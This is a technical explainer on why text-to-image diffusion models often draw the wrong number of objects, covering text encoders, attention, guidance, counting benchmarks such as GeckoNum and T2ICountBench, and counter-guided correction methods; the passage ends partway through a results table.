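# Producing the requested number of objects in text-to-image diffusion models

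## How a diffusion model turns a number word into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. Such models render glass, fur or a painting style convincingly, but they often draw the wrong number of objects. They usually draw small numbers correctly. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) notes that when a prompt asks for more than ten objects, both open and closed models rarely draw exactly that many.

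In the prompt "a photo of thirteen eggs", the number word is "thirteen" and the requested count is 13. A public test of commercial systems also asks for thirteen eggs. A picture with eleven eggs is under-generation, and one with fifteen is over-generation. Following the word through the model helps show where the number could get lost.

### The text encoder

The prompt first passes through a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. These vectors depend on context, so the one for "eggs" can contain some information about "thirteen". Many encoders also produce a pooled vector, which summarizes the whole prompt.

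Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. SD3.5 adds T5, which was trained on text alone. Some recent image models use a full language model as their encoder. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) used per-token vectors as well as the pooled vector because the pooled vector retains only coarse information about the prompt. They also froze the text encoders, so training the image network did not change how the encoders represent "thirteen".

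### Starting noise and denoising steps

Early diffusion models denoised the pixels themselves, which took a lot of computing time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the denoising into a latent space, a compressed version of the image, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network learns to compress pictures into this space and another learns to restore them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each side shrinks eightfold, so a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid of cells, and an egg 80 pixels wide spans ten cells.

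To draw the eggs, the program fills such a grid with random values from a normal distribution. These values are the starting noise. A single number, the seed, determines them, so anyone who knows the seed and the settings can repeat the run.

The network that turns noise into eggs learned its task from captioned images. In each round of training, the procedure takes the latent version of an image, mixes in noise ε, and has the network predict ε from the mixture z, the noise level t and the encoded caption c. With ε̂ for the prediction, the loss is the average of

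‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

which is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise. No term in this formula refers to a count. A caption that mentions thirteen eggs teaches the network something about thirteen only so far as knowing the number helps it predict the noise.

Generation starts from a grid of random noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current grid, the sampler removes part of it, and the cleaner grid goes into the next step. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into pixels. SD3.5 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow, in which training connects each image x to its noise ε by a straight line, z = (1 − t)x + tε, and the network predicts the direction along that line. Esser and colleagues point out that a perfectly straight path would need only one step, but in practice most of these models take a few dozen.

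Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step. Others are deterministic, so the model, its settings, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the picture. With a deterministic sampler, an experimenter can change "thirteen" to "twelve", keep everything else the same, and see how the word affects the picture. The starting noise may also contribute to wrong counts, since it influences where the objects appear.

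### Cross-attention in U-Nets

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Text comes in through its cross-attention layers, where each image position draws information from the prompt's tokens. The operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer computes the queries, Q, from the current image features, with one vector for each image position. It computes the keys, K, and the values, V, from the text encoder's output, with one of each for every token. For a given position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key to get a score for each token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, so that a large d does not produce extreme scores. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position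 receives the weighted average of the values.

If a position inside a half-formed egg puts a weight of 0.6 on "eggs", 0.2 on "thirteen" and 0.2 in total on the remaining tokens, it receives the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A position inside the neighbouring egg has similar features, so it has a similar query and receives nearly the same mixture. Within a layer, the value vector of "thirteen" is the same across the whole picture, and only its weight can vary from place to place.

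One egg can affect another only through parts of the network other than cross-attention. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), a U-Net uses convolution for local features, cross-attention to bring in the text, and self-attention, in which image positions attend to one another, for context from the whole image. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) reports that the attention layers in Stable Diffusion work on grids with sides of 64, 32, 16 and 8. The coarsest grid has 64 positions, so thirteen eggs that filled the frame would average fewer than five positions each.

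### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

SD3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that cuts the latent grid into patches of 2 × 2 cells and treats each patch as a token. Joint attention then processes text and image tokens together. The softmax formula stays the same, but the queries, keys and values come from a single sequence containing both kinds of token. *EDiT* (2025) splits this operation into attention from image tokens to image and prompt tokens, and attention from prompt tokens to prompt and image tokens. Joint attention therefore performs cross-attention and self-attention at once.

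According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions at 512 × 512 pixels. Its first 19 blocks use separate weights for text and image and combine the two only in the attention operation. The next 38 blocks process both together. SD3.5-M, the medium-sized version of SD3.5, has 24 blocks, all with separate weights, and 13 of them have an additional attention layer for the image alone.

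For a number word, the main change is that information flows in both directions between text and image. A U-Net receives the same encoded prompt at every layer and every step, while in a joint-attention model the text vectors change from block to block, a difference that *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) also stresses. The vector for "thirteen" can therefore take in information about the picture as it forms, in principle even how many eggs are already there. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether trained models do this.

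FLUX.1 has a second route for the number word, through the pooled CLIP vector. Together with the noise level, this vector determines how much each block scales and shifts its features. The scaling and shifting are the same at every position, so this route also gives every part of the picture the same information.

### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a trained model often follows its prompt only weakly. Most systems therefore apply guidance, which means that they change the model's prediction during sampling to push the image toward a condition. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard method. During training they replaced the condition with an empty token in a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling they combined the two predictions:

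guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε̂(z, c) − w · ε̂(z)

Here ε̂(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε̂(z) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. Many programs use an equivalent form, ε̂(z) + s · (ε̂(z, c) − ε̂(z)), with s = 1 + w. If the prompt moves the prediction for one cell from 0.10 to 0.14 and s is 5, the guided value is 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30. Stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them.

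Guidance magnifies the difference made by the whole prompt, so it boosts "photo", "eggs" and "thirteen" together. If that difference contains no clear push toward thirteen eggs rather than twelve, multiplying it by five will not create one.

The settings that Yue and Vance used for five open models show the usual range.

| Model | Text encoder | Denoising steps | Guidance scale |
|---|---|---|---|
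| SDXL | CLIP | 40 | 5 |
| SD3.5-M | CLIP and T5 | 40 | 4.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5, plus a pooled CLIP vector | 28 | 3.5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3-4B, a language model | 50 | 4 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | 50 | 4 |

FLUX.1-dev does not need a second prediction without the prompt because its developers trained it to imitate guided predictions, with the guidance scale as an input.

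### Why a count is harder than a colour

Compare "a photo of brown eggs" with "a photo of thirteen eggs". For the colour, a position inside an egg needs to register only that it belongs to an egg and that eggs are to be brown. The same message, sent to every position, gives the right result whether the picture holds three eggs or thirty. (With several kinds of object in one prompt, colours go wrong too. Mazur and colleagues count colour leakage, where one object takes on another's colour, among the common failures.)

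No single position in an image can make "thirteen" true. Whether a patch near the edge of a bowl of eggs should become another egg or stay part of the table depends on how many eggs there are everywhere else. Local evidence doesn't help, because if two neighbouring eggs merge into one during denoising, every patch of the result may still look like part of a good photograph of eggs.

Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Make It Count*, which introduced the correction method CountGen, that a model must keep a separate identity for every instance to draw the right number, even where instances look identical or overlap. It must then implicitly carry out a computation over the whole picture while still generating it. They add that text alone gives these models poor control over layout, meaning the position and size of objects. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao,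 Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the requirement as binding number tokens to discrete places in the image. They compare it with human counting, in which people take in sets of up to about four at a glance but have to go through larger sets deliberately, keeping track of each item. The sampling process described above has no explicit step of this kind.

This argument is based on how the models are built, and there are reasons to doubt it. Self-attention lets distant positions affect one another, so a global computation is possible. Small counts usually come out right, so some mechanism must handle them. Binyamin and colleagues also found part of what they argue is needed. Most of the SDXL layers they examined did not distinguish between instances of an object, but one self-attention layer, about halfway through denoising, gave each instance distinct features. This shows that SDXL can represent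 separate instances, but not that it uses the representation to reach a requested number.

The training data could also explain these failures. Zhao and colleagues observe that natural images are heavily skewed toward one to five objects, so a model trained on few images of thirteen objects may not have learned what "thirteen" means. Both explanations predict that accuracy falls as the requested count rises, so that pattern alone does not distinguish between them. Experiments have to change one factor at a time, such as the noise, the attention or the training data, and measure the effect on the count.

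### Measuring the error

Suppose the model draws three pictures of thirteen eggs, and they turn out to hold 13, 12 and 17.

Exact accuracy is the share of images that contain exactly the requested count, here one in three. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the drawn count and the requested one, here (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.7 eggs. Relative error divides each distance by the requested count before averaging, which gives (0 + 1/13 + 4/13) / 3, or about 0.13. The division matters when requests differ in size, because one extra egg is a larger mistake in a request for two than in a request for thirty. Neither average shows whether the model drew too many or too few, so twelve eggs and fourteen eggs score the same against a request for thirteen.

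All these measures can mislead when the requested number is large. Yue and Vance simulated a model that follows the number loosely, like a person estimating the size of a crowd without counting. For requests from 12 to 30, it was exact in only 5–7% of images, about as rarely as most of the real models they tested. Low exact accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model is estimating roughly or ignoring the number. A model that ignores the number can even have a lower relative error than one that follows it loosely. If a model always draws sixteen objects, its relative errors for requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 are 0.33, 0, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.47. Its average of 0.27 is lower than the 0.38 scored by the looser of Yue and Vance's two simulated estimators.

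Every measure also depends on a person or program counting the objects in the picture. Most studies use automatic detectors, which do worst on crowded scenes because objects hide one another, backgrounds add clutter, and the boundaries between objects become unclear. Zhao and colleagues tested CountGD, a network built for counting, on two sets of images with two to ten objects. It counted correctly in 98% of line drawings against plain backgrounds and 84% of naturalistic scenes. It also counted clean drawings of up to fifty rabbits almost perfectly, so a large number of objects was not enough to make it fail.

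Other detectors become less accurate simply because a picture contains more objects. In tests by Yue and Vance, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, gave the exact count for 85% of the pictures with twelve objects in one set of clean test pictures, and for 40% of those with thirty. When a detector undercounts, the image model appears to generate too few objects when it may not have. For this reason, *NumBench* (2026), a benchmark with requests for 1 to 100 objects, supports automatic scoring at scale only for low and middle counts.

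The usual remedy is to have people count the objects, but people often disagree. Yue and Vance had two people separately count the objects in each generated picture. The two agreed on only 50–82% of the pictures, depending on the study, and a third person settled the rest.

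## The failure is noticed and measured, 2022 to 2025

Before 2022, researchers usually scored generated pictures on realism or overall match with the prompt, so a picture with an extra dog could still score well. *TISE* (2021), a collection of metrics for image generators, describes counting as a neglected part of evaluation and proposes a score for it. The test uses 1,000 captions that mention one to four objects. A counting program compares the number of objects in each generated picture with the number in the caption.

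### DrawBench and CLIP's trouble with numbers

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's model Imagen and DrawBench, a list of 200 test prompts. One of DrawBench's 11 categories covers numbers of objects. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023) gives an example: "One cat and three dogs sitting on the grass." Raters looked at eight pictures from each of two models and chose the set that matched the prompt better, or said they had no preference. This ranks the models but doesn't measure how often each draws the right number. If one model draws four dogs and the other draws seven, raters may well prefer the first, though both are wrong.

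Saharia and colleagues had people judge the images partly because the usual automatic score uses CLIP, which they called ineffective at counting. The same weakness could affect Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP encoder for its prompts. If the encoder confuses "five" with "six", the image network may never receive a clear instruction about how many objects to draw.

Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) measured how poorly CLIP counts in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*. They assembled CountBench, a set of 540 captioned images, with 60 for each number from two to ten. For each image, they wrote nine versions of the caption that differed only in the number word, and checked which one CLIP matched most closely to the image. CLIP chose the correct caption 32% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A search for "nine hearts" using CLIP could return a picture showing the numeral 9 and eleven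 hearts.

Paiss and colleagues suggested two causes. First, people captioning images of more than six objects tend to write "a group of" or "many" instead of the exact number. In the data they filtered, examples for "ten" were about a thousand times rarer than examples for "two". Second, CLIP's training does little to teach counting even when captions include numbers, because it rewards matching an image to its caption, and the nouns are usually enough for that.

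Their remedy was to create cases in which only the number could give the answer. They collected images where an object detector found as many objects as the caption stated, then made a false caption for each by changing the number, for instance from "five dogs" to "eight dogs". If i is the vector for the image, t the vector for the true caption and t′ the vector for the false one, the added loss for one example is

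−log [ exp(i·t) / (exp(i·t) + exp(i·t′)) ]

The dot product measures how well a caption matches the image. If both captions match equally well, the loss is about 0.69. If the true caption's dot product is larger by 2, the loss drops to about 0.13. Training with this loss alongside CLIP's usual one raised accuracy on CountBench to 76%. Accuracy was 44% with the filtered images but without the new loss, and 50% with the new loss but unfiltered captions, so much of the gain depended on having both.

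Paiss and colleagues then trained two versions of Imagen, one with ordinary CLIP as its text encoder and one with the retrained CLIP. They checked by hand whether each picture showed the requested number of objects.

| Requested count | Ordinary CLIP | Retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 34% | 69% |
| 2 to 10 | 20% | 50% |

Each object count had the same number of prompts, so these averages imply that accuracy for seven to ten objects rose from about 2% to only about 27%. This is good evidence that the text encoder can limit counting accuracy. However, the paper also describes the improved generator as incorporating the counting images, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

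### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) made counting much easier to score by using an object detector. It has 80 counting prompts of the form "a photo of [number] [objects]", where the number is two, three or four. The detector reported too many doubtful extra objects when several similar ones appeared together, so Ghosh and colleagues accepted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9 for counting, compared with 0.3 for the other tasks.

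GenEval's automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 83% of the time across its six tasks, while human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On the counting task, GenEval's agreement with people was 22 percentage points higher than the CLIP-based score's. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SDXL, a larger and newer model than Stable Diffusion 2.1, was better at drawing two different objects together but no better at counting.

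The limit of four objects made detection easier but hid most of the problem. In later tests by Zhao and colleagues, a version of SD3.5-M trained with Flow-GRPO, a reward-based method, drew four objects correctly 95% of the time but five only 44% of the time.

### GeckoNum

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, built a benchmark entirely about numbers. Its name is GeckoNum, and it has 1,386 prompts in three tasks:

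- **Exact numbers (1,260 prompts).** The simplest have the form "7 kangaroos". Others add colours, positions, or a second and third kind of object.
- **Approximate amounts and zero (69 prompts).** These use expressions such as "many", "a few", "no" and "more than".
- **Parts and fractions (57 prompts).** One example is a pizza cut into three slices.

Kajić and colleagues tested twelve models from five families and generated five pictures per prompt, each from a different seed, for a total of 52,721 pictures. For the exact-number task, annotators answered questions such as "How many koalas are in the image?" without seeing the prompt, so the requested number could not influence their answers. They wrote "10+" for more than ten objects. Five people annotated every picture, and the most common answer became its count. In over 96% of cases, at least three of the five gave the same answer. The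 whole benchmark contains 479,570 human annotations.

| Model | Exact numbers | Approximate amounts and zero | Parts and fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Midjourney v6 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 48.9% |
| SD3 | 40.0% | 33.9% | 47.8% |
| Muse-B | 39.8% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Imagen-C | 34.9% | 27.0% | 50.6% |
| Muse-A | 34.8% | 21.0% | 45.1% |
| Imagen-D | 28.5% | 28.7% | 43.8% |
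| Imagen-B | 27.0% | 24.6% | 42.9% |
| Imagen-A | 26.3% | 20.0% | 41.1% |
| SD2.1 | 25.8% | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| SDXL | 22.8% | 31.2% | 43.8% |
| SD1.5 | 20.3% | 20.6% | 44.6% |
| Random answers | 10.0% | 24.6% | 50.0% |

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 led the first two tasks. Imagen-C led the third, but its 50.6% was about what random answers would score. Miscounting isn't limited to diffusion models. The two Muse models, which generate pictures by filling in masked patches instead of removing noise, also tended to draw too many objects.

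Accuracy fell quickly even at very small numbers. On the simplest prompts, DALL·E 3's accuracy dropped 18 percentage points from one object to two, 9 more from two to three, and 23 more from three to four, where it was right about half the time at best. All twelve models tended to draw too many objects, sometimes more than ten. All except DALL·E 3 also sometimes drew too few, and some pictures lacked the object altogether.

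For requests of one to four objects, ten of the twelve models did better with number words ("three") than with digits ("3"). SD3 was right 70% of the time with words and 51% with digits. The quantity is the same, so the gap must come from how the model processes the two forms. Nine models also did better with common nouns than with rare ones, which fits the idea that they partly learn combinations like "two dogs" rather than a general concept of "two".

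Adding another kind of object to the prompt reduced counting accuracy much more than adding a colour. SD3's accuracy on the number two fell by 33 points when the prompt contained a second number and noun. Most models were about as accurate with a colour in the prompt as without one.

Zero was the hardest amount in the second task. DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a watermelon with no seeds, for example.

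### T2ICountBench and rewritten prompts

GeckoNum tests exact numbers up to ten. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) went up to fifteen in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, using a benchmark called T2ICountBench. They gave 525 prompts to each of 15 models, many of them commercial. A typical prompt was "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style."

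Each model generated four pictures per prompt, and five graduate students judged them. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the four pictures had the right number of objects. This rule is generous, since the share of individual pictures that were right could be anywhere from a quarter of the reported score to the full score. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

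No model reached 50%. Google's Imagen-3 led with 43%, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 39%, and Recraft V3 came last with 25%. Scores ranged from about 60% to 80% for one to five objects, and from 10% to 30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen objects, only three models scored above 10%, and the lowest score was 2%.

The 15 models averaged 42% for objects in a home but only 21% for objects in a city, and Imagen-3 fell from 58% to 16%. When a prompt asked for eight trees in a city, the models often added more in the background. Guo and colleagues suggest that the requested number conflicts with what the models have learned about streets, which usually have many trees. Style mattered less than setting, with averages of 42% for plain pictures, 38% for cartoons and 34% for watercolours.

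If fifteen objects are too many at once, asking for smaller groups might help. Guo and colleagues tried four ways of rewriting the prompt, all for plain pictures set in a home.

| Prompt | Example of the wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "12 watermelons" | 42% |
| Grid | "12 watermelons", then "with a 3 row 4 column grid" | 34% |
| Multiplication | "3 times 4 watermelons" | 26% |
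| Addition | "5 plus 6 triangles" | 23% |
| Position | "5 triangles on the left, 6 triangles on the right" | 20% |

Every rewrite lowered the average, though a few scores rose slightly. With multiplication, DALL·E 3 went from 36% to 38%, but Adobe's Firefly 3 fell from 42% to 10%. The pictures show some of the reasons. Asked for "6 plus 6", models seemed to draw six. With "2 times 7 apples", almost all of them followed neither number. They also confused left with right and drew grids with the wrong number of rows.

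The paper's title is stronger than this experiment supports. The rewrites replaced one hard instruction with another, either arithmetic or spatial relations, and spatial relations were already among the hardest tasks for these models on GenEval. The averages also include small requests, such as two apples rewritten as "1 plus 1" apples, so a rewrite could lower the average by spoiling easy cases even if it helped with hard ones. The experiment does show that these four wordings are a poor way to request a larger number of objects, such as twelve watermelons.

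Guo and colleagues accept that the CLIP text encoder's weakness with numbers contributes to the failures. But they point out that Imagen and DALL·E 3, which they describe as using large language models such as T5 to encode the prompt, also miscount, so replacing CLIP was evidently not enough.

### Newer models on GeckoNum

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues published GeckoNum scores for several newer systems. They used only the 600 simplest prompts and annotated the results by hand. There were 80 prompts for each number from one to five and 40 for each from six to ten.

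| Requested count | GPT-4o | FLUX.1-pro | IdeogramV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 100% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 55.0% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 57.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 65.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Average over the ten counts | 71.1% | 57.1% | 31.4% |

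GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, made no errors when asked for up to three objects. These averages aren't comparable to DALL·E 3's 45.2%, because that figure also covers harder prompts that specify positions and several kinds of object.

The scores fall unevenly as the number of objects rises. FLUX.1-pro did much better with nine objects than with eight, and GPT-4o dropped from 65% at nine to 12.5% at ten. With 40 prompts per number, chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. Nine might be easier to draw than ten because nine objects fit into a three-by-three grid, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

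### Do the models estimate?

Psychologists distinguish counting from number sense, the ability to judge at a glance roughly how many objects there are. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, asked whether AI models have either ability. They borrowed two tasks from research on children and animals. In the naming task, a model is given a picture and has to state how many objects it contains. In the production task, it has to make a picture with a given number of objects.

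Five image generators were tested on producing one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. Grounding DINO, an object detector tuned for the test on 4,000 hand-labelled pictures, counted the objects in each image.

They also gave each model a "knower level", a measure that psychologists use for young children. A three-knower produces three objects at least 67% of the time when asked for three, and less than half the time when asked for another number. In *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, Rane, Ku and colleagues (2024) had already applied this theory of child number learning to Parti, an earlier Google image generator. They found that the version with 3 billion parameters did much better than the one with 350 million, but that unusual adjectives in the prompt could make the count wrong.

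| Model | Exact accuracy | Relative error | Knower level | Correlation with ideal estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 44% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5 Large | 41% | 0.26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| DALL·E 2 | 34% | 0.37 | 2 | 0.83 |
| SD2.1 | 28% | 0.39 | 1 | 0.77 |
| DALL·E 3 | 32% | 0.47 | 1 | 0.84 |

DALL·E 3, which led GeckoNum, had the largest relative error here and ranked fourth from the bottom in T2ICountBench. A model's rank on one counting benchmark is a weak guide to its rank on another. The three tests differ in their prompts, objects and counting methods. DALL·E 3 itself may also have changed; Testolin and colleagues noticed that the DALL·E models did slightly worse than in their own earlier tests.

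The last column of the table compares each generator with an ideal human estimator. When people have no time to count, their estimates follow Weber's law, so the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the number of objects. Testolin and colleagues set the ideal estimator's standard deviation at 0.15 times the number of objects, which gives 0.9 for six objects and 1.5 for ten. The ideal estimator makes no mistakes with up to four objects.

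Testolin and colleagues tabulated how often each generator produced each possible number of objects for each number requested, then correlated this table with the one for the ideal estimator. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. The researchers concluded that the best models show "sparks" of a human-like number sense, though none of them can count.

If the pattern is real, the number word only approximately controls how many objects appear in the image. A request for eight tends to produce something near eight, and the errors get larger as the requested number grows. A model that ignored the number word would not behave this way, and one that counted reliably should get nine right almost as often as three.

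It is harder to say whether the models have anything like a number sense, because the errors could widen for other reasons. Captions may become less accurate for larger groups, so that a model learns "ten" from pictures of eight or twelve. Neighbouring objects are more likely to merge in a crowded picture. The detector's mistakes in such pictures would also add to the spread.

The correlation is also a lenient test, because any model that produces roughly the requested numbers will score fairly well. DALL·E 3 matched the ideal estimator slightly better than DALL·E 2 did, despite its larger errors. GPT-4o's results on GeckoNum look quite unlike estimation. An estimator with a standard deviation of 0.15 times the number, and answers rounded to the nearest whole number, would be exactly right about 29% of the time for nine objects and 26% for ten, whereas GPT-4o scored 65% for nine and 12.5%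 for ten.

Human number sense is also abstract, in that it works in much the same way for apples and for butterflies. The generators lack this consistency. SD3.5 tended to draw too few people and too many butterflies, and the correlation between its results for different kinds of object was as low as 0.37. FLUX was more consistent, with a minimum correlation of 0.69. In a few pictures, FLUX and DALL·E 2 clearly treated the number word as a shape rather than a quantity, drawing the wrong number of dots but arranging them to form the requested digit, such as an 8.

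Testolin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They extracted numbers of countable things from the captions of two large datasets, Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, and saw the same shortage of large numbers that Paiss and colleagues had found. Round numbers such as 20 and 30 were more common than their neighbours. In some examples they checked by hand, the number in the caption did not match the picture at all.

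Testolin and colleagues doubt that the rarity of large numbers in the training data is the whole explanation. Much smaller networks have developed a rough number sense from simple black-and-white shapes, even when large numbers were similarly rare in their training. They suggest that the rich detail of real photographs may make number harder to learn, and that mismatched captions may prevent the models from linking the number word to what is in the picture.

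## Correcting the count with an outside counting network, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers began using object-counting networks to correct image generators as they run, without retraining them. The network estimates how many objects are in the image. The program compares this estimate with the requested count and adjusts something in the generator to reduce the difference.

The methods differ in what they adjust: the predicted noise, an extra token in the prompt, or the starting noise. If u stands for the adjusted numbers, C for the counter's estimate and N for the requested count, one correction is

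u ← u − η ∇L(C, N)

Here L is the counting error and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the error would grow if each number in u rose slightly, so subtracting it makes the error smaller. To compute the gradient, the program traces the error back through the counter and then through the generator. This works only if the counter is differentiable, which means a slight change in the picture slightly changes the estimate, say from 7.20 to 7.19. If a counter outputs only whole numbers, almost every slight change leaves the output at 7, and the gradient is zero.

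### Changing the predicted noise

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to Stable Diffusion in *Counting Guidance for High Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis*. At each of 50 denoising steps, their program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy grid. It passes the estimate to RCC, a network that outputs a single number for all the prominent objects in a picture. The error and the correction are

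L = ((C − N) / N)²

ε̂ ← ε̂ + s · √(1 − ᾱ) · ∇L

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, s is the strength of the guidance, and √(1 − ᾱ) is the amount of noise in the grid at that step. The gradient refers to the values in the noisy grid. The formula has a plus sign because the sampler later subtracts the predicted noise.

Suppose the prompt asks for five apples and the counter's estimate is 7.2. The error is (2.2 / 5)², or about 0.19, and its slope with respect to the estimate is 2 × 2.2 / 5² = 0.176. If raising one value in the grid by 1 would raise the estimate by 0.5, the gradient for that value is 0.176 × 0.5 = 0.088. With s = 1 and √(1 − ᾱ) = 0.8, the predicted noise at that point rises by about 0.07. The sampler then subtracts a little more there, which moves the estimate down towards 5.

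Dividing by N makes the correction weaker for large requests. With a target of twenty, the same surplus of 2.2 gives a slope of only 0.011. Kang and colleagues found that larger requests needed stronger guidance, and got their best results with s = 0.2N − 1 and a minimum of 0.01. This sets s to 3 for twenty objects but only 0.01 for five or fewer, so the best version hardly corrects small requests.

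Prompts with two kinds of object need an extra step because RCC does not distinguish between them. Kang and colleagues chose it anyway because the early estimates of the picture are too poor for a counter to recognize particular objects. Their program uses each noun's attention map, which shows where in the picture that noun has the most influence. It assigns each position to the noun with the highest attention there and counts each region separately. The maps often overlap, and Stable Diffusion drew orange-coloured eggs when asked for "three oranges and four eggs on the table", so a second correction pushes the maps apart.

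The overall improvement was small. The test had 680 prompts, covering 34 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 20. Measured with Grounding DINO, the relative error fell from 0.599 to 0.567 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.473 to 0.461 with version 2.1. The time per picture rose from 12 to 27 seconds, or to 38 seconds with two kinds of object. In 330 comparisons, people preferred the corrected picture 23% of the time and the original 12% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

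Stronger guidance damages the picture. With a prompt for eighteen suitcases, Stable Diffusion drew four without guidance and five with guidance at strength s = 1. At s = 3 it drew more suitcases but the picture was worse, and at s = 10 the picture was badly distorted.

### Learning a count token

A counter trained on clean pictures works less well on noisy ones. Zafar, Wolf and Schwartz (2024) avoided this problem in *Iterative Object Count Optimization for Text-to-image Diffusion Models* by counting objects only in finished pictures. They used SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that can make a picture in a single denoising step. Computing the gradient through one step also takes much less memory than tracing the error back through dozens.

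The program adds an extra vector, called a count token, to the encoded prompt. It generates a picture, counts the objects, adjusts the token and generates again. About 30 rounds take two minutes on one graphics processor.

The gradient comes from CLIP-Count, a network that produces a density map with high values where it detects the requested kind of object. The count is the sum of the map multiplied by a scale factor. The right factor depends on the viewpoint, which Zafar and colleagues also stress in the abstract of the version published in 2026, *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They therefore added YOLOv9, an object detector that counts more accurately but has no usable gradient. If the map adds up to 400 and YOLO detects eight objects, the program sets the factor to 8 / 400 = 0.02. The program then uses YOLO's count to determine whether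 there are too many or too few objects, and the density map's gradient to change the picture.

The test used prompts for 1 to 25 objects of 147 kinds, 20 of which YOLO could recognize. The table gives the mean absolute error according to each counter.

| Version | Error according to CLIP-Count | Error according to YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| CLIP-Count with a fixed scale | 4.1 | 11.4 |
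| CLIP-Count with the scale set by YOLO | 9.3 | 7.7 |

Each version did best when measured by the counter that had guided it. With a fixed scale, the correction removed almost three-quarters of the error measured by CLIP-Count, but less than a quarter of the error measured by YOLO. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to CLIP-Count. Some of the improvement was real, since 50 people comparing pairs of pictures judged the YOLO-scaled version more accurate 88% of the time.

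An average error of 7.7 is still large for requests of 1 to 25 objects. A generator that always drew thirteen objects would have an average error of 6.2. The uncorrected model often drew far too many objects, for example more than twenty chairs when asked for five. Reducing such surpluses lowers the average error a lot, even if the final count is still wrong.

A learned token can also work in other prompts. Zafar and colleagues trained tokens on pictures of ten objects, such as ten apples, and reused them for other kinds of object. The average error was 6.1 for similar kinds, such as strawberries, and 6.6 for unrelated ones. *QUOTA* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains two tokens, one for the count and one for the style, to help them work across visual styles too. Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the tokens on some of the styles, and the outer loop tests and refines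 them on a style held out from that round. At test time the tokens go into the prompt without further adjustment.

Sun and colleagues used SDXL with a single denoising step. Their prompts covered 19 kinds of object and counts from 1 to 25. They trained on three of four styles (photo, painting, cartoon and sketch) and tested on the fourth.

| Method | Photo | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average error |
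|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 14.8 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Count token of Zafar and colleagues, trained on photos | 7.7 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
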